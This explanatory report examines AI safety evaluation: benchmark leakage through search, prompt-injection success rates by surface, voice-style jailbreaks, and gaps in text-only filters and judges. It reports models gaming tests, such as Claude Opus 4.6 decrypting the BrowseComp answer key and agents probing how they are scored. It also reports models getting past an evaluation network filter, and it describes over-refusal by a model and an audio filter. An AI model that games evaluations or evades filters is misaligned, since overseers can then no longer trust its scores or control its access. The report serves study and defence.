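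The leakage rate also depends on where the agent searches. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to use restricted or curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. A doctor who asks such a question would be happy for the tool to find the article that answers it. Finding the article counts as leakage, and makes the score misleading, only if the benchmark is meant to test reasoning rather than the ability to find published answers.

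*Agent2World* (2025) describes a system that searches the web before writing computer models of simple environments. The developers compared everything it retrieved with the reference solutions for 50 tasks from two benchmarks and found no shared run of ten words or code fragments. That makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the same program with different variable names could pass the check. Even if the check caught every leak, finding none in 50 tasks would be compatible with leaks in up to about 6% of similar tasks.

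### When the model recognises the test

Evaluators can measure the effect of leaks on some benchmarks by turning search off. They can't do that with BrowseComp, because it tests whether an agent can find obscure information on the web. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. Encryption keeps an answer key out of ordinary search results and training data, but protects it much less against a model that can write and run code.

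The effect on the score was small. Anthropic, which develops Claude, flagged 11 unintended solutions in its best multi-agent run. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. The correction lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Since losing three answers lowered it by 0.24 points, marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9.

Both methods of correction bias the score. Marking every flagged answer wrong penalises a model that could have found the right answer legitimately, while rerunning the question gives the model a second attempt that it doesn't get on other questions. Here the choice changes the score by less than a point, but it would matter more if a quarter of the questions had leaked, as in MedMCQA.

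In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had sought to learn how it was scored.

### What blocked sites and logs can catch

Developers now try to prevent leaks and check for any that get through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes both. For BrowseComp, Anthropic blocked a list of addresses, including all of Hugging Face, and any page containing the benchmark's name. For Humanity's Last Exam, it also had another Claude model review every transcript, and it counted confirmed leaks as wrong answers.

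A filter that blocks pages naming the benchmark misses pages that reprint a question without saying where it came from. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Tongyi found its answer on Chegg, a homework site. Blocking more sites catches more leaks but also removes pages that an honest researcher would use.

Website blocks can also fail. Anthropic's monitoring found that Claude Sonnet 5 made rare attempts to get around a network filter that blocked certain websites during evaluations, and some of these attempts succeeded. Opus 5 made similar attempts. An evaluator who relied on the filter alone would have had no reason to doubt the affected scores, so a list of blocked sites is useful evidence only together with a log of what the model opened.

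Outside evaluators often can't get that log. For the commercial agents, Wang and colleagues could see only the final answers, summaries and lists of visited web addresses, not the search queries or intermediate steps. They recommend that companies release more of the record, and that evaluators have every agent search the same closed collection of documents. A closed collection makes comparisons fairer, but it removes the changing and unreliable pages that agents will have to handle in use.

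### The same model inside a product

Even with no leaks, a model's score may not describe the product built on that model. Evaluators usually run benchmarks through an *API*, which lets programs send requests directly to the model. Most people instead use a chat website, where the developer may add its own instructions, filters and search settings.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared the two routes. They sent 401 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through OpenAI's API and through the ChatGPT website, with search on and off, and repeated each request three times. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers several areas of safety. (They call the two routes "modalities", although the questions were typed text in both.)

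| Benchmark and search setting | API accuracy | Chat website accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, by up to 8 points. Both benchmarks are public, so the model might have found the answers online, but any leaks didn't offset the harm from searching. One possible reason for the drop is that many BBQ questions deliberately give too little information, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that searches for evidence may be more likely to pick a person. The study didn't test this explanation, which wouldn't account for the larger drop on SafetyBench.

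Search also changed which route scored higher. On SafetyBench, the API was 2.6 points ahead with search off and 3.8 points behind with search on. A developer who tested only the API with search off would have got the best score in the table, while many of its users would have been using a configuration that scored lower.

Some of the disagreement between the API and the website was random variation between runs. On SafetyBench with search off, two API runs chose different answers 4.3% of the time, and two website runs did so 8.2% of the time. An API run and a website run differed 10.3% of the time. The route therefore matters, but an evaluator who compared only one run from each would overestimate its effect.

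The sources differed much more than the answers. Only 4% of the web pages cited in the text of the responses were cited through both the API and the website. The API's citations are therefore poor evidence of the citations that website users see. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the product, because repeated searches through either one may also turn up different pages.

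Encarnación and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about safety than their data support. The model declined to answer only six times in 4,812 responses, usually in one run and not the next, and they argue that a guardrail people can bypass by asking again is useless. But these were multiple-choice questions about bias, and refusing to answer most of them was probably a mistake. The argument would hold if the model had been refusing to help with a weapon. The study provides little evidence about whether the website and the API refuse dangerous requests equally often.

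Tools can also reveal abilities that a test without them would miss. On Chartography, a benchmark of specialised charts, Anthropic measured 29.6% for Opus 5 without tools and 83.0% when the model could crop the image and analyse it with code. Opus 4.8 went from 17.0% to 75.0%. These gains are far larger than the difference between the two models. An evaluator who tested a model without the tools that users have would badly underestimate its ability to read a dangerous technical diagram.

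### Why a web page can act as a command

*Indirect prompt injection* means planting instructions in content that a model reads through a tool, in order to redirect it from the user's task. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise their unread email, and one of the messages contains an instruction to forward private files. The user's request is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it, and tests that send harmful requests in a chat window can't reveal this failure.

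A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, which all go through the same network. Markers can show where each part came from, but the model's tendency to follow them comes from training, and no separate mechanism prevents it from acting on instructions in the page. Most ordinary software separates data from commands more firmly. A bank's database, for example, can store any text as a customer's name without executing it.

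An agent can't ignore every instruction it reads, because a user may ask it to install a program by following steps that a stranger wrote in a document. It has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and it can make mistakes by following too many or too few. People who tried Sonnet 5 inside Anthropic complained that it was too quick to suspect prompt injections.

Tests confirm that obeying instructions hidden in outside content is a separate weakness from obeying a bad request in chat. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules, and on 3.77% of attacks through outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The direct and indirect attacks weren't matched, so the 75-fold difference isn't purely an effect of the route,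 but nobody could have predicted the indirect failure rate from the direct one.

### Results for coding, screens and browsers

Anthropic publishes separate results for three *surfaces*, or settings where an agent works. In coding, the agent reads and edits files. In computer use, it looks at a screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. In browser use, it reads web pages as text or screenshots. The table combines results from the Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 cards, all with extended thinking (reasoning before acting) on. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

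| Model and safeguards | Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Computer use: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Browser: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, off | 0.56% (13) | 0.54% (1) | 3.70% (11) |
| Opus 5, on | 0.18% (4) | 0.25% (1) | 0% (0) |
| Sonnet 5, off | 0.31% (7) | 2.25% (4) | 0.93% (9) |
| Sonnet 5, on | 0.09% (5) | 1.46% (4) | 0% (0) |
| Mythos 5, off | 0.45% (8) | 0.82% (4) | 29.7% (71) |
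| Mythos 5, on | 0.41% (11) | 0.46% (3) | 0% (0) |
| Opus 4.8, off | 7.03% (23) | 7.14% (7) | 31.5% (81) |
| Opus 4.8, on | 2.09% (15) | 5.11% (8) | 0.08% (1) |

The attackers differed between columns, so the results don't show that browsers are more dangerous than code. For coding, Anthropic used an automated attacker that had practised on earlier models. For computer use, the same tool practised directly on the test cases. The browser attacks came from professional red-teamers, and Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model always encountered the attack. Comparisons between models within a column are more reliable.

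The safeguards also differ between settings. In coding and computer use, a detector inspects what the tools return before the model acts on it. The browser tests add a second filter that can block dangerous actions. Together they stopped almost every attack, whereas the detector alone made little difference to Mythos 5 in coding. The results don't show how much of the browser improvement came from the second filter. By the rule of three, even zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a weakness in about 2% of similar ones.

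An earlier test shows how much the version of the safeguards matters. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts per environment against Opus 4.5. The attack success rate (ASR) was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Readers of a card that listed only "safeguards on" could not tell whether the effect was negligible or large. These rates are not directly comparable with the 31.5% browser rate for Opus 4.8, a later model, because Anthropic had changed the test by then.

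OpenAI measures resistance instead of attack success. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that defence against indirect injection rose from 96.23% for the previous model to 99.79% for Astra, averaged over all queries. This cuts the failure rate from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of 18. But OpenAI had trained Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and used GPT-Red evaluations for this test. The score therefore measures Astra's resistance to a kind of attacker it was trained against, and a new attacker might succeed more often.

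An earlier OpenAI experiment shows how much the attacker matters. In a set of injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% and human red-teamers in 13%. The human result alone would have made the model look fairly safe.

### From one attempt to two hundred

An attacker can try more than once, so a small failure rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

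1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts are independent, an attacker facing the previous model's failure rate of 3.77% would have a 32% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 100. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, those chances fall to 2% and 19%. An attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance against the older model and about 330 against Astra.

Independence here means that earlier attempts don't change an attempt's chance of success. The calculation also assumes that this chance is the same in every scenario. Anthropic's results show how far off the calculation can be. In coding, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, so the formula predicts that 200 attempts at each scenario would break 67% of them, or about 27 of the 40. The actual number was 13. In computer use, the formula predicts about 9 of 14 scenarios, but the 15 or so successes in 2,800 attempts all came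 from one scenario.

The formula overestimates because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks never work in one scenario and work 2% of the time in another. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts will break 63% of scenarios. But 100 attempts would never break the first scenario and would have an 87% chance of breaking the second, for an average of 43%. Differences between scenarios always make the formula's prediction too high.

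Opus 4.6 is a more extreme case. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on it in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The formula gives a 79% chance of success after eight attempts, but in Anthropic's test the success rate reached 78.6% after 200.

An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. The first-attempt rate then understates the risk, and no formula can replace a test with many attempts. Developers should therefore publish both the rate per attempt and the share of scenarios that eventually fail. Astra's 99.79% is a rate per query, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the failures are spread over many tasks or concentrated in a few that fail nearly every time.

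If an attack exposed 100,000 users' agents to one planted instruction each, and each agent had a 0.21% chance of following it, the expected number of failures would be 210, whether or not the failures were independent. But if all the agents run the same model and read the same page, their failures may be correlated, and the likely outcomes may be almost no failures or thousands of them.

### Does a good score on one surface predict another?

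A model that does well on one surface still needs to be tested on the next, though a bad score does seem to be a useful warning. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 had the highest ASR of the four models on all three surfaces. Mythos 5 was about as robust as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in coding, but its browser ASR was 8 times that of Opus 5 and 32 times that of Sonnet 5. The coding result would have given a company no warning of this before it connected Mythos 5 to a browser without safeguards.

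VentureBeat reports a sharper contrast for Opus 4.6, which withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment but failed 17.8% of the time on a single attempt in computer use.

Settings that help on one surface can hurt on another. Turning on extended thinking lowered Opus 4.8's attack success rate in coding from 17.4% to 7.0%, but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. A developer who turned it on because of the coding results would have made the browser agent easier to attack.

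Even the ranking of surfaces by vulnerability depends on who is attacking. Against Sonnet 5, the automated attacker did seven times better in computer use than in coding. In a week-long contest that Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan, human attackers succeeded on 0.07% of their attempts in computer use and 0.1% in coding. Each part of the contest had only three or four scenarios, so the small difference between these rates means little, but the contest didn't reproduce the large gap found in the automated test.

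Two tests of OpenAI's models also disagree, ranking three versions of GPT-5.6 in opposite orders of safety. In OpenAI's own test, the attack success rates were 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On a benchmark of attacks collected by Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

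These results still don't isolate the effect of the input's form. Anthropic's browser test gives one combined rate for attacks the model saw in screenshots and attacks it read as page text, so we can't tell which form the model was more vulnerable to. A matched comparison would put the same planted instruction at the same stage of the same task, once as page text, once in a document and once in a screenshot. Evaluators would also need to check that the model had read the instruction each time.

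## What do automated judges, filters and transcripts miss when the input is not text?

Evaluators can't listen to every call or look at every screenshot, so they rely on software for most checks. Software that reads only text misses whatever the words leave out, such as a caller's distress, a reply in the wrong voice or the contents of a photo. Checks that accept sound and images catch some of this, but current ones are poor at judging tone. Text checks still work well for a large group of failures, answers whose words are harmful in themselves, because the words read the same however the request arrived.

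A *filter* runs inside the finished product and blocks or flags inputs and outputs, whereas a judge model usually scores responses in a test.

### One call, from recording to score

Suppose someone in tears is holding a packet of painkillers and asks a voice assistant, "How many of these can I take?" A good answer depends on noticing the distress. The table shows what happens to the call at each stage of a typical system.

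| Step | What happens | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The app captures the sound, often with noise reduction | Faint or distant sounds |
| Transcript | A separate model writes down the words | The crying, and any word it gets wrong |
| Input filter | A text filter checks the transcript | Any sign that this isn't a routine question |
| Voice model | The model receives the recording and speaks a reply | Possibly nothing, but it may ignore the crying |
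| Output filter | A text filter checks the words of the reply | The assistant's tone and voice |
| Judge | A judge model scores the written conversation | How either side sounded |

The voice model doesn't use the transcript, so what it understood the caller to say can differ from what the transcript shows. OpenAI tells developers to treat the transcript as "a rough guide". In an example from OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the transcript reads "I had otoo accident", while the voice model correctly understood "auto accident". A wrong transcript can also look plausible. A developer using Google's voice service complained in a forum post, *Gemini Live API*, that "My wifi doesn't work" had become "My wife isn't well" in the transcript, although the model had answered the real question. A judge reading that transcript would probably fail the correct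 answer because it would seem unrelated to what the user said. We can't tell from these two examples how common such errors are.

The transcript may also arrive after the model has started to reply, too late for an input filter to stop the reply from starting, according to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*. According to the guide's Korean edition, *음성 에이전트 구축*, output checks run on every 100 characters of the reply by default and usually finish before the user hears the words, because speaking takes longer than generating text.

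Developers can reduce the mismatch by asking the voice model for a transcript in a second request, though that transcript still contains only words. In OpenAI's examples, the second request costs 3 to 5 times as much as the separate transcription model if it includes only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it includes the whole conversation.

Another option is to convert the speech to text, give the text to an ordinary language model and convert its answer back to speech. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends this design when the developer wants to run policy checks before the model responds. The filter and the model then work from the same words, but the model can no longer detect, for example, that a caller is crying.

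### The same words in a different voice

The way someone says a harmful request can change whether a model helps. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (prosody is the pitch, rhythm and loudness of speech), Qian and Li (2026) had speech software read 100 harmful requests in six styles without changing the words. They removed five requests because of transcription errors, poor audio or duplication, and played the rest to Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024.

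| Delivery | Harmful answers out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 |
| Panicked | 38 |
| Angry | 35 |
| Fast | 32 |
| Commanding | 29 |
| Whispered | 28 |

An evaluator with only the transcripts would see 95 requests that got 4 harmful answers in one run and 38 in another, but couldn't tell why. Typed requests also got 4 harmful answers, so an evaluator who tested only those wouldn't know there was a problem.

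The study doesn't show which feature of the voice matters, because the panicked version was both faster and more variable in pitch than the neutral one, and the commanding version used a different speaker. Adding emotional wording to a flat voice produced 11 harmful answers, while the panicked style alone produced 38, more than three times as many. Qian and Li compare the 11 with 44 for emotional speech, but the panic figure is a fairer comparison because the 44 counts every request that succeeded in at least one of the six styles.

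Synthetic voices don't seem to be the whole explanation. Three people each recorded 20 of the requests in a panicked voice, and 25 of the 60 recordings got harmful answers. The study includes no results for the same people speaking calmly, so it doesn't show whether the panicked delivery made a difference.

The GPT-4o result is weaker. At least one of the six versions succeeded for 15 of the 95 requests (15.8%), compared with 1.5% for typed requests and 2.1% for neutral speech. But the first figure is based on six attempts per request, and the others on only one. If each attempt had an independent 2.1% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed about 12% of the time. Repetition could therefore account for much of the increase, though this calculation probably overestimates its effect, as it did for prompt injections. Playing the neutral recording six times would have shown how much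 repetition contributed.

The words are harmful in all six versions. A text filter applied to an accurate transcript will treat the panicked and neutral versions the same way, and will block both if it detects the harmful request. The transcript therefore shows that the request was dangerous, but not why the model failed. The painkiller call is harder for a text filter because only the caller's voice suggests danger.

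### Failures that exist only in the sound

During testing in 2024, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice in its replies without being asked. A transcript would have looked normal. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes two safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to use a few preset voices and added a classifier that checks the audio as the model generates it and stops the reply if the voice doesn't match a preset.

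In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct. That percentage would be much lower in normal use, where imitation is rare. If half the test clips contained a wrong voice, about 4% of the normal clips must also have set off the classifier. At that rate, if imitation occurred in one conversation in 10,000, the classifier would cut off about 400 normal conversations for each real case. The true number could be very different because OpenAI didn't publish the mix of clips. OpenAI did acknowledge that its safeguards were ending more non-English conversations than necessary.

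Spoken replies can contain unwanted music, sound effects or an erotic tone. For most of its safety tests, OpenAI scored only the words of GPT-4o's replies. It reported that 95% of text answers and 93% of spoken answers were safe. These scores are good evidence that refusals carried over to speech, but they don't measure how the replies sounded.

The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI has since extended these safeguards to voice models that listen and speak at the same time. The system checks both sides of the conversation as it happens and can interrupt the reply, play a spoken warning or end the call. Red-teamers also tried impersonation, childlike voices and distorted audio. OpenAI says the models followed its policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default, but it gives no rate for unprompted imitation, so outsiders can't tell how much rarer the 2024 failure has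 become.

### Can an audio model judge tone?

If transcripts lose the tone, an evaluator could use a judge that listens to the recording. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested 11 models in this role. They had speech software read the same sentence with two different emotions and prepared a suitable reply to each. The judge received one recording and chose the better of the two replies. In a harder version, a user became frustrated at one of two points in a longer conversation, and the right reply addressed what had gone wrong there. Guessing would be right half the time.

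| Test | Best judge, one recording | Median person, one recording | Best judge, both recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 65.3% | 63.0% | 91.0% |
| Conversation | 54.5% | 90.0% | 79.4% |

On single sentences, the best judge did about as well as a typical person, but people found that task hard too. In the conversations, people were nearly always right, while the best judge scored close to chance.

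The last column comes from a matching task, in which the judge received both recordings and paired each with a reply. Gemini 3 Pro's 91.0% shows that it can detect the difference between the voices. But an evaluator scoring a real call has only one recording, so the lower figure is the relevant one. Even that figure depended on a prompt telling the model to pay attention to emotion, without which it scored 55.2%.

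In two separate tasks, Miller and colleagues also asked the models to name the emotion and to choose a reply for an emotion described in text. Even when Gemini 3 Pro got both right, it chose the wrong reply to the recording 26% of the time. Checking that a judge recognises emotions is therefore not enough to validate it.

Audio models infer tone from the words, which is one likely source of error when they act as judges. *ParaS2S* (2025) reports this bias and tries to train it away with recordings that have the same words but different speaking styles. A judge with this bias would tend to classify "That's wonderful news" as cheerful even if the speaker was being sarcastic.

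Automatic speech judging looks much better in *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), where a judge's ranking of voice systems, based on 416 pairs of responses, had a correlation of 1.00 with the human ranking in English and 0.90 in Chinese. Both results can be true, because ranking systems is easier than judging each response. Suppose people prefer system A to system B in 80% of pairs, and a judge agrees with them on a random 60% of pairs. The judge will prefer A in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of pairs. With enough pairs, it will rank A first, as people do, even though it misjudges about 40% of the pairs. A developer could use such a judge to choose between two assistants, but not to find the calls in which an assistant mocked a distressed user.

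### How well filters work on speech, images and video

A filter that analyses sound directly can be sensitive to how words are spoken in a way that a transcript filter isn't. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) put an audio filter called VoiceShield in front of ten open models and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Spoken input | No filter | With filter |
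|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Jailbreak prompts read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Requests in varied voices and languages | 45.8% | 44.1% |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the jailbreak prompts but was much less effective against plain harmful requests, which suggests that it detects typical jailbreak wording better than harmful subjects. It made almost no difference when the delivery varied. That test counts an attack as successful if any of several versions works, so the filter could stop most of the recordings and still score badly. The language varied as well as the delivery, so the words weren't always the same. With VoiceShield, refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.1% to 30.7%.

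Filters do seem able to apply what they learn in one modality to another. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, trained filters for text, images, video and audio, each time leaving one modality out of the safety training. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision, P) and the share of unsafe items caught (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

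A perfect filter scores 100.

| Modality tested | F1 when training included it | F1 when training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

Leaving a modality out of training lowered scores by at most 3.4 points. The paper gives averages of 81.8 and 79.4, but those match only the first three rows, and including audio lowers them to 77.5 and 75.8. The filters also started from Qwen2.5-Omni, which could already process all four modalities. The experiment therefore shows that examples of unsafe text, images and video can teach such a model to recognise unsafe speech. It does not show that a filter can handle a kind of input it has never encountered.

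The audio average also hides a large difference between test sets. The larger, 7-billion-parameter OmniGuard model scored 87.8 on written prompts read by a synthetic voice but 43.7 on MuTox, a collection of audio clips labelled for toxicity. GPT-4o dropped from 81.6 to 38.7. The two sets measure somewhat different things, so the voice alone may not explain the drop. But Zhu and colleagues made the synthetic test with the same method as their training data, and a developer who used only that test would greatly overestimate how well the model handles other audio.

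Accuracy can be misleading when most images are safe. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a filter designed for conversations about images, classified every image as safe when it received images alone. Its average accuracy was still 64.2% because that share of the images was safe, but its F1 score was zero because it flagged none of the unsafe ones.

A filter can also be much better at catching some harms than others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports tests of a monitor that checked the prompts, any uploaded images and the finished picture. Of the prompts, which were designed to produce forbidden images, 77.0% led to a safe image, 21.9% were blocked, and 1.09% led to an unsafe image that a user would have seen. For sexual content, the system blocked 89.1% of prompts and let unsafe images through for 0.52%. For criminal and other wrongdoing, it blocked only 10.2% and let unsafe images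 through for 2.86%. Leaving out the prompts that led to safe images, the system missed fewer than 1% for sexual content and about 22% for wrongdoing. The 22% is a rough estimate, because the percentages fit about 245 wrongdoing prompts, which would make the 2.86% only seven images. Software also decided which images were unsafe, and any that it failed to recognise would have counted as safe.

### What one moderation service checks

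Developers who don't build their own filters can use OpenAI's free moderation service, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. As of November 2026, OpenAI's documentation lists seven of these categories as text-only.

| Category | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment, with or without threats | Yes | No |
| Hate, with or without threats | Yes | No |
| Advice on illegal acts, violent or not | Yes | No |
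| Sexual content involving minors | Yes | No |
| Self-harm, including intent and instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Other sexual content | Yes | Yes |
| Violence, graphic or not | Yes | Yes |

(For suspected images of child abuse, OpenAI offers approved organisations a separate classifier.)

If a developer submits an image without text, the service returns a score of 0 for the text-only categories. A photo of a page that explains how to make a weapon would therefore score 0 for advice on violent crime, which looks like a clean result even though the service never checked that category. The response lists the input types that each score covers, so a developer who checks that list can tell an unchecked category from a safe one. Extracting the words from the photo and submitting them as text would also help, but it wouldn't help with a threatening picture that has no words.

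OpenAI's *omni-moderation* accepts neither audio nor video, according to its model page. Developers have to send a transcript or individual frames, which leaves out tone and movement. For agents, the service checks what the model sends to a tool and what the tool returns, as long as both appear in the conversation. It doesn't check the tool's name or description, which may also come from an unknown third party.

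### When a text filter on the output is enough

Many of these gaps don't matter if the harm is in the words of the answer. Working malware is the same text whether the user typed the request, spoke it in a panic or split it between a sentence and a picture, so a filter on the output can catch it without understanding the request. Output filters are most useful for split requests. Models refuse these least reliably, and a filter on the input may miss them because each half looks harmless.

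Automated judges are fairly good at deciding whether written answers are harmful. In the study of voice styles, two AI models and a keyword rule voted on each answer. On a sample of 200, their agreement with the majority of three human raters was 0.76, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The raters' agreement with each other was 0.78 on a similar scale.

Qian and Li also tested a defence that combined a text check with checks for unusual delivery and risky responses. The simpler of two versions reduced the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one style from 46.3% to 6.3%, and wrongly refused 2.8% of harmless emotional recordings. Removing the text check weakened the defence more than removing either of the other two checks. The 6.3% is probably too low, because the defence used Llama Guard 3, which was also one of the three judges. An answer that Llama Guard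 3 wrongly classified as safe could get past the defence and then receive a safe vote from the same model.

The filter also has to run before the user sees the answer. When an app displays a reply as the model writes it, OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only once the reply is complete, so the developer has to hold back the text or use a filter that checks it in pieces.

An output filter that reads only text fails when the words are harmless without their context.

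| Failure | Can a text filter on the output catch it? |
|---|---|
| Malware instructions in reply to a spoken or pictured request | Yes |
| "Yes, you can mix them", about a photo of two cleaning products | No, the danger is in the photo |
| The wrong dose, misread from a photo of a medicine box | No, the correct dose is in the photo |
| A stranger's name, worked out from their face or voice | Rarely, because a name looks harmless |
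| A reply in the user's own voice | No, the words are normal |
| Harmful instructions drawn inside a generated image | Only if other software first extracts the words |
| An agent forwards private files because a web page told it to | Only if the filter also checks the agent's actions |

A text filter misses convincing descriptions of images the model never received, just as it misses the wrong dose, because nothing in the words shows that either is false.

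When a failure depends on a photo, a filter has to check the photo and the text together to catch it. Zhu and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I want to fly" and attaches a picture of a person on a rooftop. Separate text and image filters could pass both, while a filter that considers them together can recognise a possible suicide risk. That filter still has to interpret the picture correctly. If the assistant approved a dangerous mixture because it didn't recognise the bleach in a photo, a filter built on a similar model may well approve it too.

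## How much published safety testing covers inputs other than text?

Text gets far more published safety testing than any other input, but there doesn't seem to be a current figure for how much more. The most commonly cited figure is three years old and is based on classifying tests by the model's output rather than its input. For new models, the best evidence is in the developers' system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports dozens of tests and mentions image inputs in two of them.

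### Where the "200 evaluations" come from

The vast majority of more than 200 known AI safety evaluations focus on text-based systems, according to *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025). The claim comes from *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind survey of evaluations applied to generative models and published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. The survey found only four evaluations that tested audio and none that tested video. An earlier version, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), found that 75% of evaluations tested text.

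The count was ten months old when Rauh and colleagues published it in October 2024. Contreras repeated it in July 2025 as a description of the evaluations known at that time.

The claim also changed slightly as others repeated it. Rauh and colleagues sorted evaluations by the type of output each one examined, so a test that shows a model a photo and scores its written answer should count as a text evaluation, and a test that gives an image generator a written prompt counts as an image evaluation. The survey is therefore good evidence that few people had tested generated sound and video by the end of 2023. We can't use it to work out what share of tests used images or speech as inputs, which could be higher or lower than 25%.

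Contreras's own study has the same limitation, since it scored 20 models on 250 typed prompts. The testing platform behind it is multimodal in that it can also evaluate pictures generated from typed prompts, but it doesn't test how a model handles a picture from a user.

The number of evaluations is a poor measure of coverage because many of them test nearly the same thing. Of the 95 evaluations of stereotyping and toxic content in the survey, 23% measured whether models associate jobs with men or women. Rauh and colleagues trace this focus partly to Winogender and WinoBias, two datasets that researchers built for the narrower problem of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers adopted them as general tests of social bias in language models, and OpenAI drew on the same idea to test its image generator DALL-E 2. Text evaluations gave much less attention to biases involving age, religion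 or disability, and this narrow focus carried over to images.

Rauh and colleagues think text dominates safety testing because language models spread first, not because anyone had concluded that other modalities were safer. Researchers have since built many tests for other inputs, including Pan and colleagues' benchmark, which covers 24 forms of input. A developer who leaves out images, speech or video can no longer blame a lack of public tests.

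### What OpenAI tested for GPT-6 Astra

Astra accepts text and images and answers in text, according to Roboflow, a computer-vision company. OpenAI advertises it as the best computer-use model in the world, so many of the images it receives are probably screenshots. The next table lists the main groups of safety and dangerous-capability tests in OpenAI's September 2026 system card.

| What the test measures | Image inputs | Origin of the test |
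|---|---|---|
| Refusal of forbidden requests that combine text and images | Yes | Reused from ChatGPT Agent |
| Virology troubleshooting | In some questions | Existing set from SecureBio |
| Unintended actions in computer and browser tasks | Unclear | Unclear |
| Prompt injection, including computer use | Unclear | GPT-5.6 tests, plus attacks from 2026 contests |
| Safe answers to difficult requests from real conversations | No mention | Reused |
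| Jailbreaks in biology, violence and cybersecurity | No mention | Prompts built to defeat earlier models |
| Health advice | No mention | Existing HealthBench sets |
| Other laboratory troubleshooting | No mention | Three existing sets |
| Biological design | No mention | Three new tests, one kept |
| Cyberattack skills | No mention | Mix of new and existing |

The card's section on vision has three sentences and a table. OpenAI reran image tests it had introduced with ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that browses the web and operates a computer. It reports that Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a decline on hateful content was not statistically significant.

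OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) was devoted entirely to image input, which OpenAI was then making widely available for the first time. Some of the reduction in coverage since then is reasonable, because image input is no longer new and rerunning the same tests lets OpenAI compare one generation with the next. This comparison is useful because the difference between text and image refusals has changed between generations in several model families.

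The tests may be too easy. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores for four older OpenAI models in six areas: hate, extremism, illicit content, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. The lowest of the 24 scores is 93.5%. The main GPT-5 model averaged 99.2%, so a newer model could hardly score higher.

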